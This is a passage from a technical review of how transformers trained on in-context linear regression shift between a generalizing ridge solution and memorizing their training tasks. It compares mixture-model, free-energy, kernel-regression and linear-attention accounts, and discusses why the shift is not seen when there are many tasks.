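No algorithm can compute C exactly, so they estimate it from the size of a compressed file. For each predictor, the file contains the Python code without comments and any data the code needs, which for dMMSE includes the full table of tasks. They leave out shared libraries, which would add the same amount to both estimates. They compress the file with four standard programs and use the smallest result.

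The penalty depends strongly on the exponent β. Random numbers hardly compress, so if the table stores each number in 32 bits, 64 tasks in eight dimensions take up about 16,000 bits. The penalty on dMMSE would then exceed 11,000 with β = 1 but be below 100 with β = 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues found that fixing β at 1 penalizes complexity far too strongly. The best value also falls as the network's layers become wider. They interpret this as a sign that larger networks penalize complexity less, and these networks do memorize more.

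File size is a questionable measure of complexity inside a network, because a transformer may find a short piece of code hard to implement or a large table easy to store. In classification with 16-dimensional inputs, the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size, but the networks strongly preferred to memorize when there were few items. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those three conditions, but their model still gave memorization too little weight in some cases. They needed no such correction for linear regression. They call the assumed link between file size and complexity inside a transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest that measures such as the LLC might improve on it.

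### How well the mixture fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for each combination of dimension, sequence length and layer width. Each fit covered many checkpoints from 11 training runs with different M. They used 80% of the combinations of N and M for fitting and kept the rest for testing. They applied the model only after an initial period of training, once some mixture of ridge and dMMSE described the network well.

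In linear regression, the mean R² between the model's predictions and the network's was 0.97. The fitted weight p had a correlation of 0.99 with the relative distance, which was not used in the fit. Removing any of the three parameters made the model worse. Without α, for instance, it predicted much faster memorization than occurred. The three-parameter model is also far more constrained than an earlier method that fitted a separate weight to every combination of N and M, which would take over 900 parameters for many of these experiments.

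The R² is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because ridge and dMMSE agree closely once a sequence contains many examples. With 64 tasks and 32 examples in eight dimensions, their mean squared difference is roughly 0.7, while the outputs have a variance of about 8. If R² is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the model explains, a model that always used the wrong predictor would still have an R² of about 0.9. The correlation with the relative distance is better evidence, because it tests whether the formula gives the correct weight.

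The fits also miss part of the time course. According to the formula, every network should eventually match dMMSE completely, but at a constant learning rate some networks stopped short of it. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the predicted curve, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked after a warmup of 500 steps but failed after one of 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not cover this deviation.

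### The crossing time

The network is halfway between ridge and dMMSE when η = 0. Solving for N gives the crossing time:

N\* = (ΔC / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

As M grows, the penalty ΔC rises and the loss gap ΔL shrinks, and both changes delay the crossing. The exponent, which equals 2 when α = 0.5, amplifies the delay. If the penalty doubles while the loss gap halves, the crossing comes 16 times as late, compared with 4 times for an ideal learner with α = 0.

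For a fixed loss gap and large M, the formula gives a crossing time that grows roughly as M^(β/(1−α)). This is slower than linear if β is less than 1 − α, so the prediction of faster-than-linear growth depends on the fitted parameters and the shrinking loss gap.

In the urn task, the crossing times that Wurgaft and colleagues measured grew faster than the number of urns and mostly followed the formula, but the two for the largest numbers of urns came later than predicted. They attribute this to the declining effect of their learning rate schedule over very long runs. Some of the steep growth at those sizes may therefore come from the schedule rather than the trade-off.

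A stricter theory would predict these times without fitting anything to the networks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object that the mixture model is "phenomenological", since it assumes a power law and a preference for simplicity instead of deriving them. They analyze the same urn task, described as documents drawn from a fixed set of topics. For a Bayesian learner that makes the best use of its training documents, the average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is approximately

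(number of topics × vocabulary size) / (2 × number of training words)

The amount of data needed to memorize therefore grows in proportion to the number of topics, while the amount needed to learn the general solution stays the same. The general solution only counts words in the context and applies one simple rule to the counts. So with enough topics, the model learns the general solution first. Both predictions matched the behavior of one-layer transformers, without any parameters fitted to the results.

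This linear law is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' faster growth. Cagnetta and Christensen measure the size of a fixed set of training documents, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues count training steps on fresh data. The law gives the amount of data the best possible learner needs, and gradient training can need much more. It still explains why a general solution appears first, without requiring compression to estimate the complexity of either predictor.

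### How the two accounts compare

Both accounts predict the same order of events, but they measure different things:

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competing solutions | Regions of weight space | The ridge and dMMSE formulas |
| Complexity | LLC of trained networks | Compressed size of code and data |
| Growth of the complexity penalty | With log n | None during training |
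| Growth of the evidence for dMMSE | With n | With N^(1−α) |
| Parameters fitted to predictions | None | Three per series of runs |
| Result | Order of events at low, middle and high M | Predictions at each checkpoint, crossing time |

Carroll and colleagues measure the complexity of actual networks, so they can't measure the complexity of a solution that no network reaches. Wurgaft and colleagues can compute a complexity for dMMSE at any M, but they have to assume that file size, raised to a fitted power, reflects how hard a solution is for a transformer. Their parameter α also lets evidence accumulate more slowly than it would for a Bayesian learner, which the free energy formula does not allow.

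### Whether the fit shows two mechanisms

A network whose predictions match a mixture of ridge and dMMSE need not contain separate circuits for the two. A single mechanism that gradually changes could produce the same outputs. Turnbull and Simon found that the general solution rises and falls even in kernel regression, which has fixed features and cannot form circuits. They also emphasize that they did not fit their theory to training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not describe mechanisms, and leave open how a network would compute and apply the mixture weights.

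The mixture also differs from a fully Bayesian learner. In the model, p depends on the amount of training and on M but not on the context. A learner that assigned probability to both priors would update their weights with every example. Given a sequence from a new task, it would soon shift to ridge because none of the training tasks would fit. It would keep its ability to solve new tasks with little loss of accuracy on the training tasks. Networks that have memorized their training tasks fail on new ones, so they don't make this shift reliably. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from the training tasks, where this difference is harder to detect, and they name new tasks as an important extension.

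To look beyond point predictions, Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer that outputs a probability distribution for each y, and had it extend a context with many of its own outputs. Fitting a linear rule to each completed sequence gives one task that is plausible under the network's predictions, and many repetitions give an approximate posterior over tasks. With M = 32, this posterior first came close to the one behind ridge and later moved toward the one behind dMMSE, so the transition appears in the distribution over tasks as well as in the point predictions.

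With M = 8, however, the posterior for a context from a new task matched neither of the two. Aswadi and colleagues' method relies on conditions that are hard to verify for a trained transformer, so they could not determine whether the network differs from both or the method fails in this case. If the network does differ, a mixture of two predictors cannot fully describe it on new tasks. Even an exact match of posteriors would describe only the network's behavior and would not show what computation produces it.

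### The dispute over "non-Bayesian" learning

Raventós and colleagues called the ridge solution "non-Bayesian" because Bayes' rule with the true training prior gives dMMSE instead. A network that keeps the ridge solution behaves as if it had the wrong prior.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions. Ridge is the Bayesian solution for tasks drawn from the Gaussian that generated the training tasks. Bayes' rule can also favor ridge for a learner that has seen only the training tasks, if the learner prefers simple predictors and gains evidence slowly. On this view, in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these two constraints, except in networks that do not reach dMMSE.

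Carroll and colleagues instead apply the label to training, using the term "non-Bayesian pre-training". A Bayesian learner over weights would eventually adopt dMMSE for any finite M, provided that the network can represent it well enough. If networks trained on many tasks never adopt it, their training departs from Bayesian inference.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use "Bayesian" in a sense closer to that of Raventós and colleagues. They split an in-context learner's error into the unavoidable uncertainty about the task and a "Bayes gap", the mean squared distance between the network's predictions and those of the best predictor for the training distribution. With a finite set of tasks, that predictor is dMMSE, and the Bayes gap equals the excess training loss. A network that moves from ridge to dMMSE becomes more Bayesian in this sense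 while it gets worse at new tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer with bounded inputs. The proof assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on its data, so it doesn't address the path that gradient descent takes.

These positions differ mainly over which prior and which inference "Bayesian" refers to, and measuring a network's predictions could not settle that. Calling a predictor Bayesian also conveys little by itself, since very different predictors can be Bayesian under a suitable choice of prior. Wurgaft and colleagues' version is testable because it allows only two predictors and three fitted parameters, so it could have failed to match the networks.

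## Explanation by the order in which task statistics are learned

The free energy and mixture accounts treat ridge and dMMSE as two alternative solutions that a model can reach during training. Turnbull and Simon explain transience using only dMMSE. They argue that a model learns dMMSE from the start, beginning with its simplest parts, which on their own are close to ridge regression. They derive this from kernel regression, where the features stay fixed during training.

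### Kernel regression and its eigenfunctions

A kernel k(z, z′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights that fit the training outputs. Here each input is a whole context written as one vector, which contains K complete examples (x, y) followed by the query x_q, whose output the learner must predict. With K = 16 and D = 8, the vector has 152 entries. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers kernels that depend only on the norms of the two vectors and their dot product. Such a kernel has no built-in information that the vector contains pairs or that a linear rule relates x to y.

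The eigenfunctions of a kernel determine what it learns first. They are the functions φ_i that satisfy

E[ k(z, z′) φ_i(z′) ] = λ_i φ_i(z)

where the average runs over training contexts z′ and λ_i is the eigenvalue. Any target function can be written as a sum of these components. After training on n contexts, the learner has on average acquired the fraction

λ_i / (λ_i + ζ)

of the i-th component, where ζ is a number that falls as n grows. If a component's eigenvalue is ten times ζ, the learner has 91% of it, and if the eigenvalue is a tenth of ζ, the learner has 9%. Components with larger eigenvalues therefore come first. Without regularization, ζ takes the value at which all the fractions add up to n. Each training context in effect pays for one component, so a component must wait until n is roughly the number of components with larger eigenvalues.

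The target in this problem is dMMSE, the best predictor on the training distribution.

### Three phases of learning

For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the eigenvalues fall as polynomial degree rises, where a term's degree is the number of context entries it multiplies together. Only odd-degree terms help to represent the dMMSE prediction, because the prediction changes sign when every entry does, and even-degree terms don't. Flipping all the signs leaves each product of x and y unchanged but reverses the query.

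In the first phase, the learner acquires the degree-one term, μ·x_q, where μ is the mean of the training tasks. This prediction does not depend on the examples.

The second phase adds a term built from the sum

s = Σ_j y_j x_j

over the examples. For standard Gaussian inputs, each product y_j x_j is on average equal to the task t, so s/K is a crude estimate of the task. Leaving out a small correction for noise, the learner's estimate becomes

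t̂ = μ + (s − Kμ)/(K + D + 1)

The prediction t̂·x_q now contains products of one y, one x and the query, so it has degree three. It also works for new tasks because the sum s is informative about any task.

In the third phase, the learner starts using products of several entries of s. The weight it gives each product depends on how well the product correlates with the output. Two entries of s contribute two task entries on average, and the output contributes a third, so the weight depends on the average product of three task entries over the M training tasks. For a product of three entries of s, the weight depends on the average product of four task entries.

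Each cumulant measures what one of these averages adds to the lower-order ones. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third measures asymmetry, and the fourth, also called kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, but a finite set of draws from a Gaussian has nonzero higher cumulants by chance, with entries of order 1/√M. These deviations are specific to the training tasks, so learning them makes the estimate less accurate on new tasks.

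| Degree | Computed from the examples | Statistic of the training tasks that first enters in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | mean |
| 3 | s | covariance |
| 5 | products of two entries of s | third cumulant |
| 7 | products of three entries of s | fourth cumulant |

In the one-dimensional example with the tasks +1 and −1, the dMMSE estimate simplifies to tanh(s/σ²), a steep step from −1 to +1 as s passes zero. The two tasks have the same mean (0), variance (1) and third cumulant (0) as the Gaussian, but their fourth cumulant is −2 instead of 0. A learner that proceeds by degree first fits a straight line to the step and begins to bend the line only at degree seven, with a term in s³. With 16 random inputs and σ² = 0.25, the best line is s/18.25. For the new task 0.4, s is 6.4 on average, so the line gives an estimate of 0.35, while the full step gives 1.

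The calculation behind the general theory is approximate. It assumes that the kernel's weight on each degree falls quickly, and Turnbull and Simon only sketch a proof of their method for finding the eigenfunctions. The formula for the learned fractions is exact only under idealized conditions. In numerical checks, they found good agreement with the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for four kernels in four dimensions, and with the predicted learning curves for 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks in five dimensions. With D = 1, the learning-curve formula fails near the point where the learner can just fit all its data, so the example above illustrates the terms but not the timing.

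### How close the second phase comes to ridge regression

Ridge regression multiplies the same sum, s = Xᵀy, by (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹. With many more examples than dimensions, XᵀX is close to K times the identity matrix, so ridge roughly divides s by K. The degree-three estimate also divides s by a fixed number but, unlike ridge, doesn't correct for the particular inputs in the context.

That correction matters at the usual settings. On average, the degree-three term recovers a fraction K/(K + D + 1) of a new task, which is 0.64 for K = 16 and D = 8. With σ² = 0.25, the squared error of the best degree-three estimate is about 2.9, compared with about 0.3 for ridge and 8 for an estimate of zero. A degree-five term with only one y partly corrects for the inputs and would raise the recovered fraction to 0.85, but a kernel learns it later because its eigenvalue is lower.

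Transformers get much closer to ridge than this. When its loss on new tasks was lowest, Panwar and colleagues' network trained on 256 tasks agreed with ridge at every context length, which no degree-three function can do. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that, when the tasks have little skewness, networks that can learn features often learn the correcting term earlier than a kernel would. So I would not take "a low-degree polynomial" as a literal description of the general solution in transformers.

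Another of their results is exact and does not depend on polynomial degree. Replacing the M training tasks in the dMMSE prior with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance makes the posterior mean equal to the ridge regression estimate with that mean and covariance, at any context length. A model that has learned only the mean and covariance of its training tasks therefore does ridge regression.

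In this sense, the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network that underfits should learn the one underfitting solution that works on new tasks. A possible answer is that a moderately large sample of tasks shares its mean and covariance with the distribution it was drawn from, while its higher cumulants mostly depend on which tasks happened to be drawn.

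With few tasks, even the covariance is unreliable. M tasks vary around their mean in at most M − 1 directions, so eight or fewer training tasks in eight dimensions do not vary in at least one direction. In that direction the learner keeps predicting the mean, whatever the examples are. This fits Panwar and colleagues' finding that the loss on new tasks never improved with 2 to 8 training tasks. With 16 tasks, the variance still ranges from roughly 0.1 to 2.9 across directions, and with 256 tasks from roughly 0.7 to 1.4.

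The theory also gives a rough estimate of the number of samples needed for the second phase. About K²D²/2 quadratic functions of the context have larger eigenvalues than the degree-three term, so a kernel needs about that many contexts to learn the term, or 8,192 for K = 16 and D = 8. None of these functions helps with the prediction, but the kernel needs enough contexts to account for them because it cannot adapt its features to the problem. Turnbull and Simon therefore say that feature learning isn't required for in-context learning but makes it more efficient. The estimate applies to kernel regression solved exactly on n contexts, and it doesn't predict how many sequences gradient descent would need.

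### Random-feature networks

Exact kernel regression is impractical for large n because it requires inverting a matrix with one row per training context. In the example with 16 tasks in five dimensions, Turnbull and Simon trained kernels on at most 50,000 contexts. The rise in error on new tasks in that example comes from a theoretical curve, which they extended to 10¹² contexts.

The rise was observed directly in two-layer random-feature networks, where the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights are trained. With 8 tasks in four dimensions and 5 examples per context, the error on new tasks fell below that of dMMSE after 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences, as the network learned the degree-three term. The error was lowest when that term was fully learned. From about 10⁷ sequences onward, the degree-five term grew and the error rose back toward that of dMMSE.

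However, Turnbull and Simon chose the fixed features to approximate a kernel whose predictions are always linear in the query and contain no even-degree terms. This removes most of the useless functions that a standard kernel must learn first. They expect standard kernels to behave the same way with enough data, which is plausible given the theory, but the full rise and fall has been seen only with the tailored features.

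A second experiment, run only once, used four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and identity covariance, which forces them to be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per context, the fraction K/(K + D + 1) is 0.96, and the network should do almost as well as ridge once it has the degree-three term. It did so from about a million sequences onward, and it showed no sign of memorizing the four tasks in the rest of the run, which lasted about 800 million sequences. Turnbull and Simon expect it to memorize them eventually.

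Four well-placed tasks can therefore be enough for a general solution. But random-feature networks memorize very slowly, and the context was unusually long, so we can infer little from this result about how long a transformer would stay general with four tasks.

Turnbull and Simon also varied the number of tasks from 1 to 1,024 in eight dimensions. The error on new tasks was close to that of dMMSE with up to 4 tasks, then moved toward that of ridge as the number rose to about 64. This resembles the effect of task diversity that Raventós and colleagues found in transformers, but Turnbull and Simon stopped these runs when the degree-three term was nearly complete, and the degree-five terms would have needed at least 100 times as many sequences. More tasks helped here because they brought the mean and covariance of the training tasks closer to those of new tasks. There was hardly any memorization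 of finer statistics to prevent. A plot of final error against the number of tasks is therefore not enough to show that a network trained on few tasks has learned dMMSE.

### Transformers trained on modified task sets

The most direct test for transformers changes the higher cumulants while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. They adjusted every task set to have a mean of exactly zero and a covariance of exactly the identity. The sets differed as follows, where the size of a cumulant is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

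- The first set consisted of ordinary Gaussian draws after this adjustment. Its fourth cumulant had a size of 5.2 to 5.7.
- The second contained 128 tasks and their negatives, which makes all odd cumulants zero. An optimizer moved the tasks until the fourth cumulant had fallen from 7.95 to 2.39.
- The third had the same symmetric form, with a fourth cumulant of at most 0.002.

All the transformers first approached the ridge regression solution. Those trained on the ordinary draws then memorized the training tasks, and those trained on draws with a reduced fourth cumulant memorized them later. The transformer trained on draws with the fourth cumulant removed stayed near the ridge solution for the whole run.

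Once the mean and covariance match the Gaussian's, ridge and dMMSE can differ only through higher cumulants, so it was certain in advance that any network that memorizes would use them. The timing is more informative, because all three sets still have a memorizing solution that is far from ridge. Turnbull and Simon plotted each set's dMMSE error to show that the small differences between these solutions do not explain the delay.

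The first two sets differ in two ways, since the ordinary draws also have a third cumulant, of size 1.6. The two symmetric sets give a cleaner comparison, but the optimizer also reduced a measure of the sixth cumulant, so the delay may not be due to the fourth cumulant alone. That would still agree with the theory that the model learns low-order deviations from a Gaussian first.

The runs were also short. Each transformer was trained for 300,000 steps with batches of 64, or 19.2 million sequences, about 15% of the number in a standard run by Raventós and colleagues. The theory predicts that the last transformer would also memorize, but much later, and the experiment shows a delay without establishing its length.

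It also does not show how the transformers compute their predictions. They may learn lower-order statistics first without using anything like the kernel's polynomials. Turnbull and Simon tracked the individual polynomial terms in the kernel and random-feature models, but for the transformers they report only errors on training and new tasks. Their analysis is also limited to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They believe it extends to other kinds of in-context learning but have not tested this.

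### One solution learned in parts, or two in competition

In a random-feature network, the training loss is a quadratic function of the trainable weights. It has no separate low-loss region for ridge, so the free energy comparison between ridge and dMMSE does not apply. These networks still generalize first and memorize later, so transience does not require competition between two regions of weight space or between two circuits.

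It could still occur in transformers, whose loss has a far more complicated shape. Weights that encode only the covariance of the tasks may form a separate region, with a lower local learning coefficient than weights that encode every task. The order by cumulants and the order by complexity would then be the same. Kernel regression is itself biased toward simplicity, because it gives the same predictions as a Bayesian learner that expects large contributions from components with large eigenvalues and small ones from the rest.

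The mixture account is harder to reconcile with the order of learning. A mixture with a weight of 0.2 on dMMSE contains a fifth of every higher-degree term, and all these terms grow together as the weight rises. In Turnbull and Simon's account, they grow one after another. Measuring the terms in a transformer during the shift would help distinguish the two accounts. A good overall fit to the predictions would not, because both accounts start near ridge and end at dMMSE.

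The modified task sets are also a problem for the mixture formula, which predicts the time of the shift from the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE and the size of the task table. Ridge's loss on the training tasks depends only on their mean and covariance, which are identical in all three sets, and dMMSE's loss should differ little. The symmetric sets need a smaller table, if anything, because half of their tasks are the negatives of the other half. The formula therefore predicts a shift at about the same time for all three sets, or earlier for the symmetric ones, but the transformers trained on the symmetric sets shifted later or not at all. This delay could fit the free energy account if memorizing a nearly Gaussian task set requires more precise weights. Testing this would require the local learning coefficients of these transformers.

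### Why linear attention stops at the second phase

Many mathematical theories of in-context learning use linear attention. Ordinary attention turns similarity scores into weights with exponentials and makes the weights add up to one, while linear attention uses the scores directly. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, simplify a single layer of this kind to the predictor

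ŷ = x_q · [ A·(1/K) Σ_j y_j x_j + b·(1/K) Σ_j y_j² ]

where the D × D matrix A and the vector b are the trainable weights. Both terms have degree three. The first is the sum s from the second phase, and there are no terms of higher degree. For the tasks +1 and −1, this model can draw a line through the step but cannot bend it. Turnbull and Simon therefore say that such models cannot express the memorizing solution and cannot exhibit transience.

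Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe a transition from memorization to generalization. They compare the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks, in the limit where D is large, K and M are proportional to D, and the number of training sequences is proportional to D². With long contexts and plenty of data, the gap between the two errors is proportional to 1 − M/D when M is below D, and zero when M is above it. In eight dimensions the transition is therefore at 8 tasks, far below the hundreds or thousands of tasks at which transformers stop moving away from the ridge solution during training.

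Below this boundary, the training tasks do not span the space, and the model never learns to use the missing directions. This failure comes from the covariance of the training tasks and can occur without the model recognizing any individual task. The boundary grows in proportion to D, much like the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured in transformers, but those thresholds mark a different event.

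*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. The training tasks affect the model's error through their sample covariance. If new tasks vary mainly in directions where the training tasks vary little, adding more training tasks can raise the error. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear rule that generates the outputs with a nonlinear one. The model then learns only the linear part of the rule, and the rest acts as noise. Adding more tasks or more data does not remove the resulting error.

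*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that linear attention cannot memorize. It derives the exact course of training for one layer of linear attention and reports a memorization phase. In ten dimensions the model has 110 relevant weights. With 10 training sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose, but with 100 sequences the loss on new tasks fell steadily.

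Each of Bai and Huang's training sequences has its own task, and the model is trained on the same few sequences throughout. With 10 sequences and 110 weights, it can fit every training output without learning a rule that generalizes. The experiments on transient ridge rule out this ordinary overfitting by using fresh sequences. The loss on new tasks also did not fall before it rose, so the model did not lose an earlier general solution. Bai and Huang's result is compatible with Turnbull and Simon's claim about dMMSE.

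The broader claim that linear attention cannot exhibit transience at all needs a small qualification, because its weights can still adapt to the covariance of the training tasks more closely than is best for new tasks. Suppose 16 training tasks in eight dimensions have a variance of 2.9 in one direction, with K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. In that direction, the best weight for the training tasks recovers 0.81 of a task on average, while the best weight for new tasks recovers 0.63. As training moves the weight from zero, past the best value for new tasks, to the best value for the training tasks, the squared error on new tasks in that direction falls from 1 to 0.37 and then rises to 0.41.

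## Why the shift is not seen when tasks are many

The free energy and mixture accounts both imply that a network will eventually leave the ridge solution, however many tasks it trains on. But when the number of tasks is above the threshold, the regression networks have stayed near ridge even in the longest training runs so far.

Carroll and colleagues consider whether the network trains too briefly, has too little capacity, or loses its ability to change late in training, but they reach no firm conclusion. Their term for the puzzle, "non-Bayesian pre-training", does not explain it. Another possibility is that with many tasks, a network gains too little by moving away from ridge regression.

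### Too little training

The main evidence against this explanation is that the threshold of Raventós and colleagues' smaller network did not move when they trained it four times as long. Their learning rate declined during training, but its sum over the run also quadrupled, so the decline did not cancel out the longer training.

How much this result rules out depends on how steeply the time of departure from ridge grows with M. If it grows as M^p, four times as much training raises the largest M at which a departure fits into the run by a factor of 4^(1/p):

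- For p = 0.47, the exponent that Raventós and colleagues measured at smaller M, the threshold should have risen 19-fold.
- For p = 1, it should have risen fourfold.
- For p = 2, it should have doubled.

The threshold was located only to within a factor of two, so a smaller rise could have been missed. The unchanged threshold is therefore strong evidence against a time limit with a small exponent, but not against one with an exponent above 2.

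Such steep growth is possible. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues made their runs with 512 urns five times as long as those with 256 to observe the shift. If the shift itself came five times as late, p would be about 2.3.

Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection. With 256 and 362 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum before step 30,000 of 150,000. If training had ended too early for networks near the threshold to shift, the minimum should have come near the end of the run.

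However, the minimum marks only the start of the shift. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks began moving away from ridge early in the run and were still slowly doing so when it stopped, so a longer run might have taken them further.

### The dispute over slow drift

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge, citing the relative drift toward dMMSE in their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks.

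These values of M are a poor test of the claim. Raventós and colleagues made it about networks trained on more tasks than a threshold number, which was at least 2,048 even for their smaller network. That network has the same embedding size, 64, as those of Wurgaft and colleagues, and it did move away from the ridge solution when trained on up to 1,024 tasks. Raventós and colleagues would therefore expect a drift toward dMMSE at 256 or 512 tasks.

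In the short runs of Wurgaft and colleagues, 256 and 512 tasks count as above the threshold only because the loss on new tasks had not yet risen when training ended. Their setup also had one-eighth of the noise variance and 32 examples per sequence instead of 16.

The paper's main text makes the same point about larger M, but the evidence there is from the urn task. In that task, the relative distance rises slowly even with many urns, which makes a similar drift in regression more plausible but does not demonstrate it. A direct test would track both distances as a regression network trains on, say, 8,192 tasks.

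We also can't predict from the drift where a network will end up. Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks leveled off before they reached dMMSE, so it is risky to assume that a rising curve will keep rising.

### Too little capacity

Training can favor the memorizing solution only if the network's weights can represent a version of it that predicts better than ridge regression. With enough tasks, a network of fixed size must become unable to represent one, but it is unclear whether this happens near the measured thresholds.

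A rough test compares the size of the task table, which contains M × D numbers, with the number of weights. The weight counts for the networks of Raventós and colleagues are estimates from the layer sizes:

| Network | D | Weights | Threshold in M | Task table as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | 8 | 0.2 million | 2,048 to 4,096 | 8 to 17% |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | 8 | 1.6 million | 16,384 to 32,768 | 8 to 17% |
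| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 8 | 9.4 million | about 16,000 | 1.4% |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 32 | 9.4 million | about 66,000 | 22% |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 8 | 2.65 million | 256 to 362 | 0.1% |

A capacity limit could explain the first two rows, where eight times as many weights go with a threshold eight times as high, but it does not fit the other rows. The 12-layer network has six times as many weights as the 8-layer one but no higher threshold in eight dimensions.

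The effect of dimension is a stronger objection to the idea that capacity sets the threshold. A task in 32 dimensions takes four times as many numbers to store as one in eight, so with a fixed capacity the threshold should fall about fourfold. Instead it rose fourfold, which made the task table at the threshold 16 times as large in a network of the same size. The standard deviation of the noise also doubled, but this would save only about one bit per stored number. Capacity therefore cannot have set this network's threshold in eight dimensions.

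Carroll and colleagues' network seems to have enough weights to store about 300 tasks. But it must also use the examples to work out which task applies and then retrieve that task, and two layers may be too few to do this well for hundreds of tasks. Their threshold rose only slightly with layer width, and they did not vary the number of layers.

Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers to their smaller network raised its threshold. Increasing weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold of their standard network. Both effects are consistent with a capacity limit, though either change could also affect how fast a network memorizes.

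### Blurred memory

A network that is short of capacity might store all its tasks imprecisely. The blurred, or smoothed, version of dMMSE that Raventós and colleagues tested represents this case. If the Gaussian cloud around each training task t_m has variance ε², the estimate is

t̂ = Σ_m β_m · (XᵀX + (σ²/ε²)I)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + (σ²/ε²)t_m)

where the weights β_m add up to one and favor the clouds that fit the examples best. Each term is a ridge regression that shrinks the estimate toward t_m instead of toward zero. As ε goes to zero, the formula becomes dMMSE. For very large ε, the prior is much broader than the true distribution of tasks, and the estimator does badly on new tasks for that reason.

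In the one-dimensional example with tasks +1 and −1 and ε² = 0.25, the smoothed estimate after the single observation of 0.6 is 0.72, compared with 0.98 for dMMSE and 0.48 for ridge. For the new task 0.4 with 16 examples, the smoothed estimate is about 0.43, while dMMSE gives 1.00. Smoothing can therefore make a memorizing predictor quite good at new tasks, so it is a serious alternative explanation for generalization.

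With 8,192 or more training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' networks beat even the best smoothed estimator. This rules out equal blurring of every task, but the networks could still store some tasks sharply and use ridge regression for the rest. Such a network could do almost as well as ridge on new tasks and would also beat the smoothed estimator.

### Partial memorization of Markov chains

Partial memorization does occur in a related problem. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from M fixed Markov chains. Each chain moves among ten states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The general solution estimates these probabilities from the transitions in the context. The memorizing solution identifies the training chain that produced the sequence and retrieves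 that chain's probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues compared a network's loss on each chain with that of the general solution. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss was lower by more than 0.001. Networks trained on unlimited chains cannot have memorized any, and their loss typically differs from the general solution's by about this much.

The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and fitting such curves gave estimates of where the share would level off. By these estimates, networks trained on more than about 2⁸ (256) chains would memorize only some of them, even in the long run. The estimated share falls as the number of training chains, M, grows, and a straight line through the estimates reaches zero near 5,000 chains.

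They obtained a similar limit from the time between the appearance of the general solution and the point where the training loss falls below that solution's loss. This time grew approximately as

1/(7,000 − M)²

so it would become infinite near 7,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations from the same kind of network. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is hard to detect directly, because the loss keeps declining slowly and a network might still memorize if trained long enough.

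Their evidence that capacity causes the limit comes from a simplified model of the memorizing circuit. An encoder turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, the model averages these vectors over the sequence, and a decoder predicts from the average and the current state. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers reduced tenfold the largest M at which memorization helped, while the encoder's depth made little difference, so identifying the chain was easier than retrieving its probabilities.

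A different process sets the lower end of the range in which the general solution is transient. Below about 94 chains, the networks never learned the transition-based solution because memorization developed faster. Slowing the development of the general circuit roughly doubled this boundary, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it tenfold. The upper and lower limits therefore need separate explanations, which referring to a single "task diversity threshold" can obscure.

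The numbers do not carry over to regression, because each chain has 90 free probabilities to store while a task in eight dimensions has eight numbers, and nobody has identified the memorizing circuit in the regression networks. But partial memorization could easily have gone unnoticed there. A network that had memorized half its tasks and used ridge for the others would appear, on average over tasks, to lie between the two predictors. Carroll and colleagues' networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended training between the two, and their joint trajectory PCA followed only one task.

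### Loss of the ability to change

Networks may become less able to learn new solutions as training proceeds, which Carroll and colleagues call neuroplasticity loss. The threshold roughly coincides with the values of M at which the critical time begins to overlap with the general fall in the local learning coefficient (LLC). If many weights collapse to nearly zero during this fall, as they did in Hoogland and colleagues' smaller network, a network that has not begun to memorize by then may no longer be able to.

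The only evidence so far is that the timing roughly coincides. A network may also be able to recover after its layer normalization weights collapse. If one of these weights is zero but the next layer's weights for that entry are not, the gradient can still move it away from zero. Recovery becomes difficult only when both are near zero.

Above the threshold, more training also brought the networks of Raventós and colleagues closer to ridge regression, so a general inability to learn can't explain their result. The networks may still have lost the ability to develop a memorizing solution in particular.

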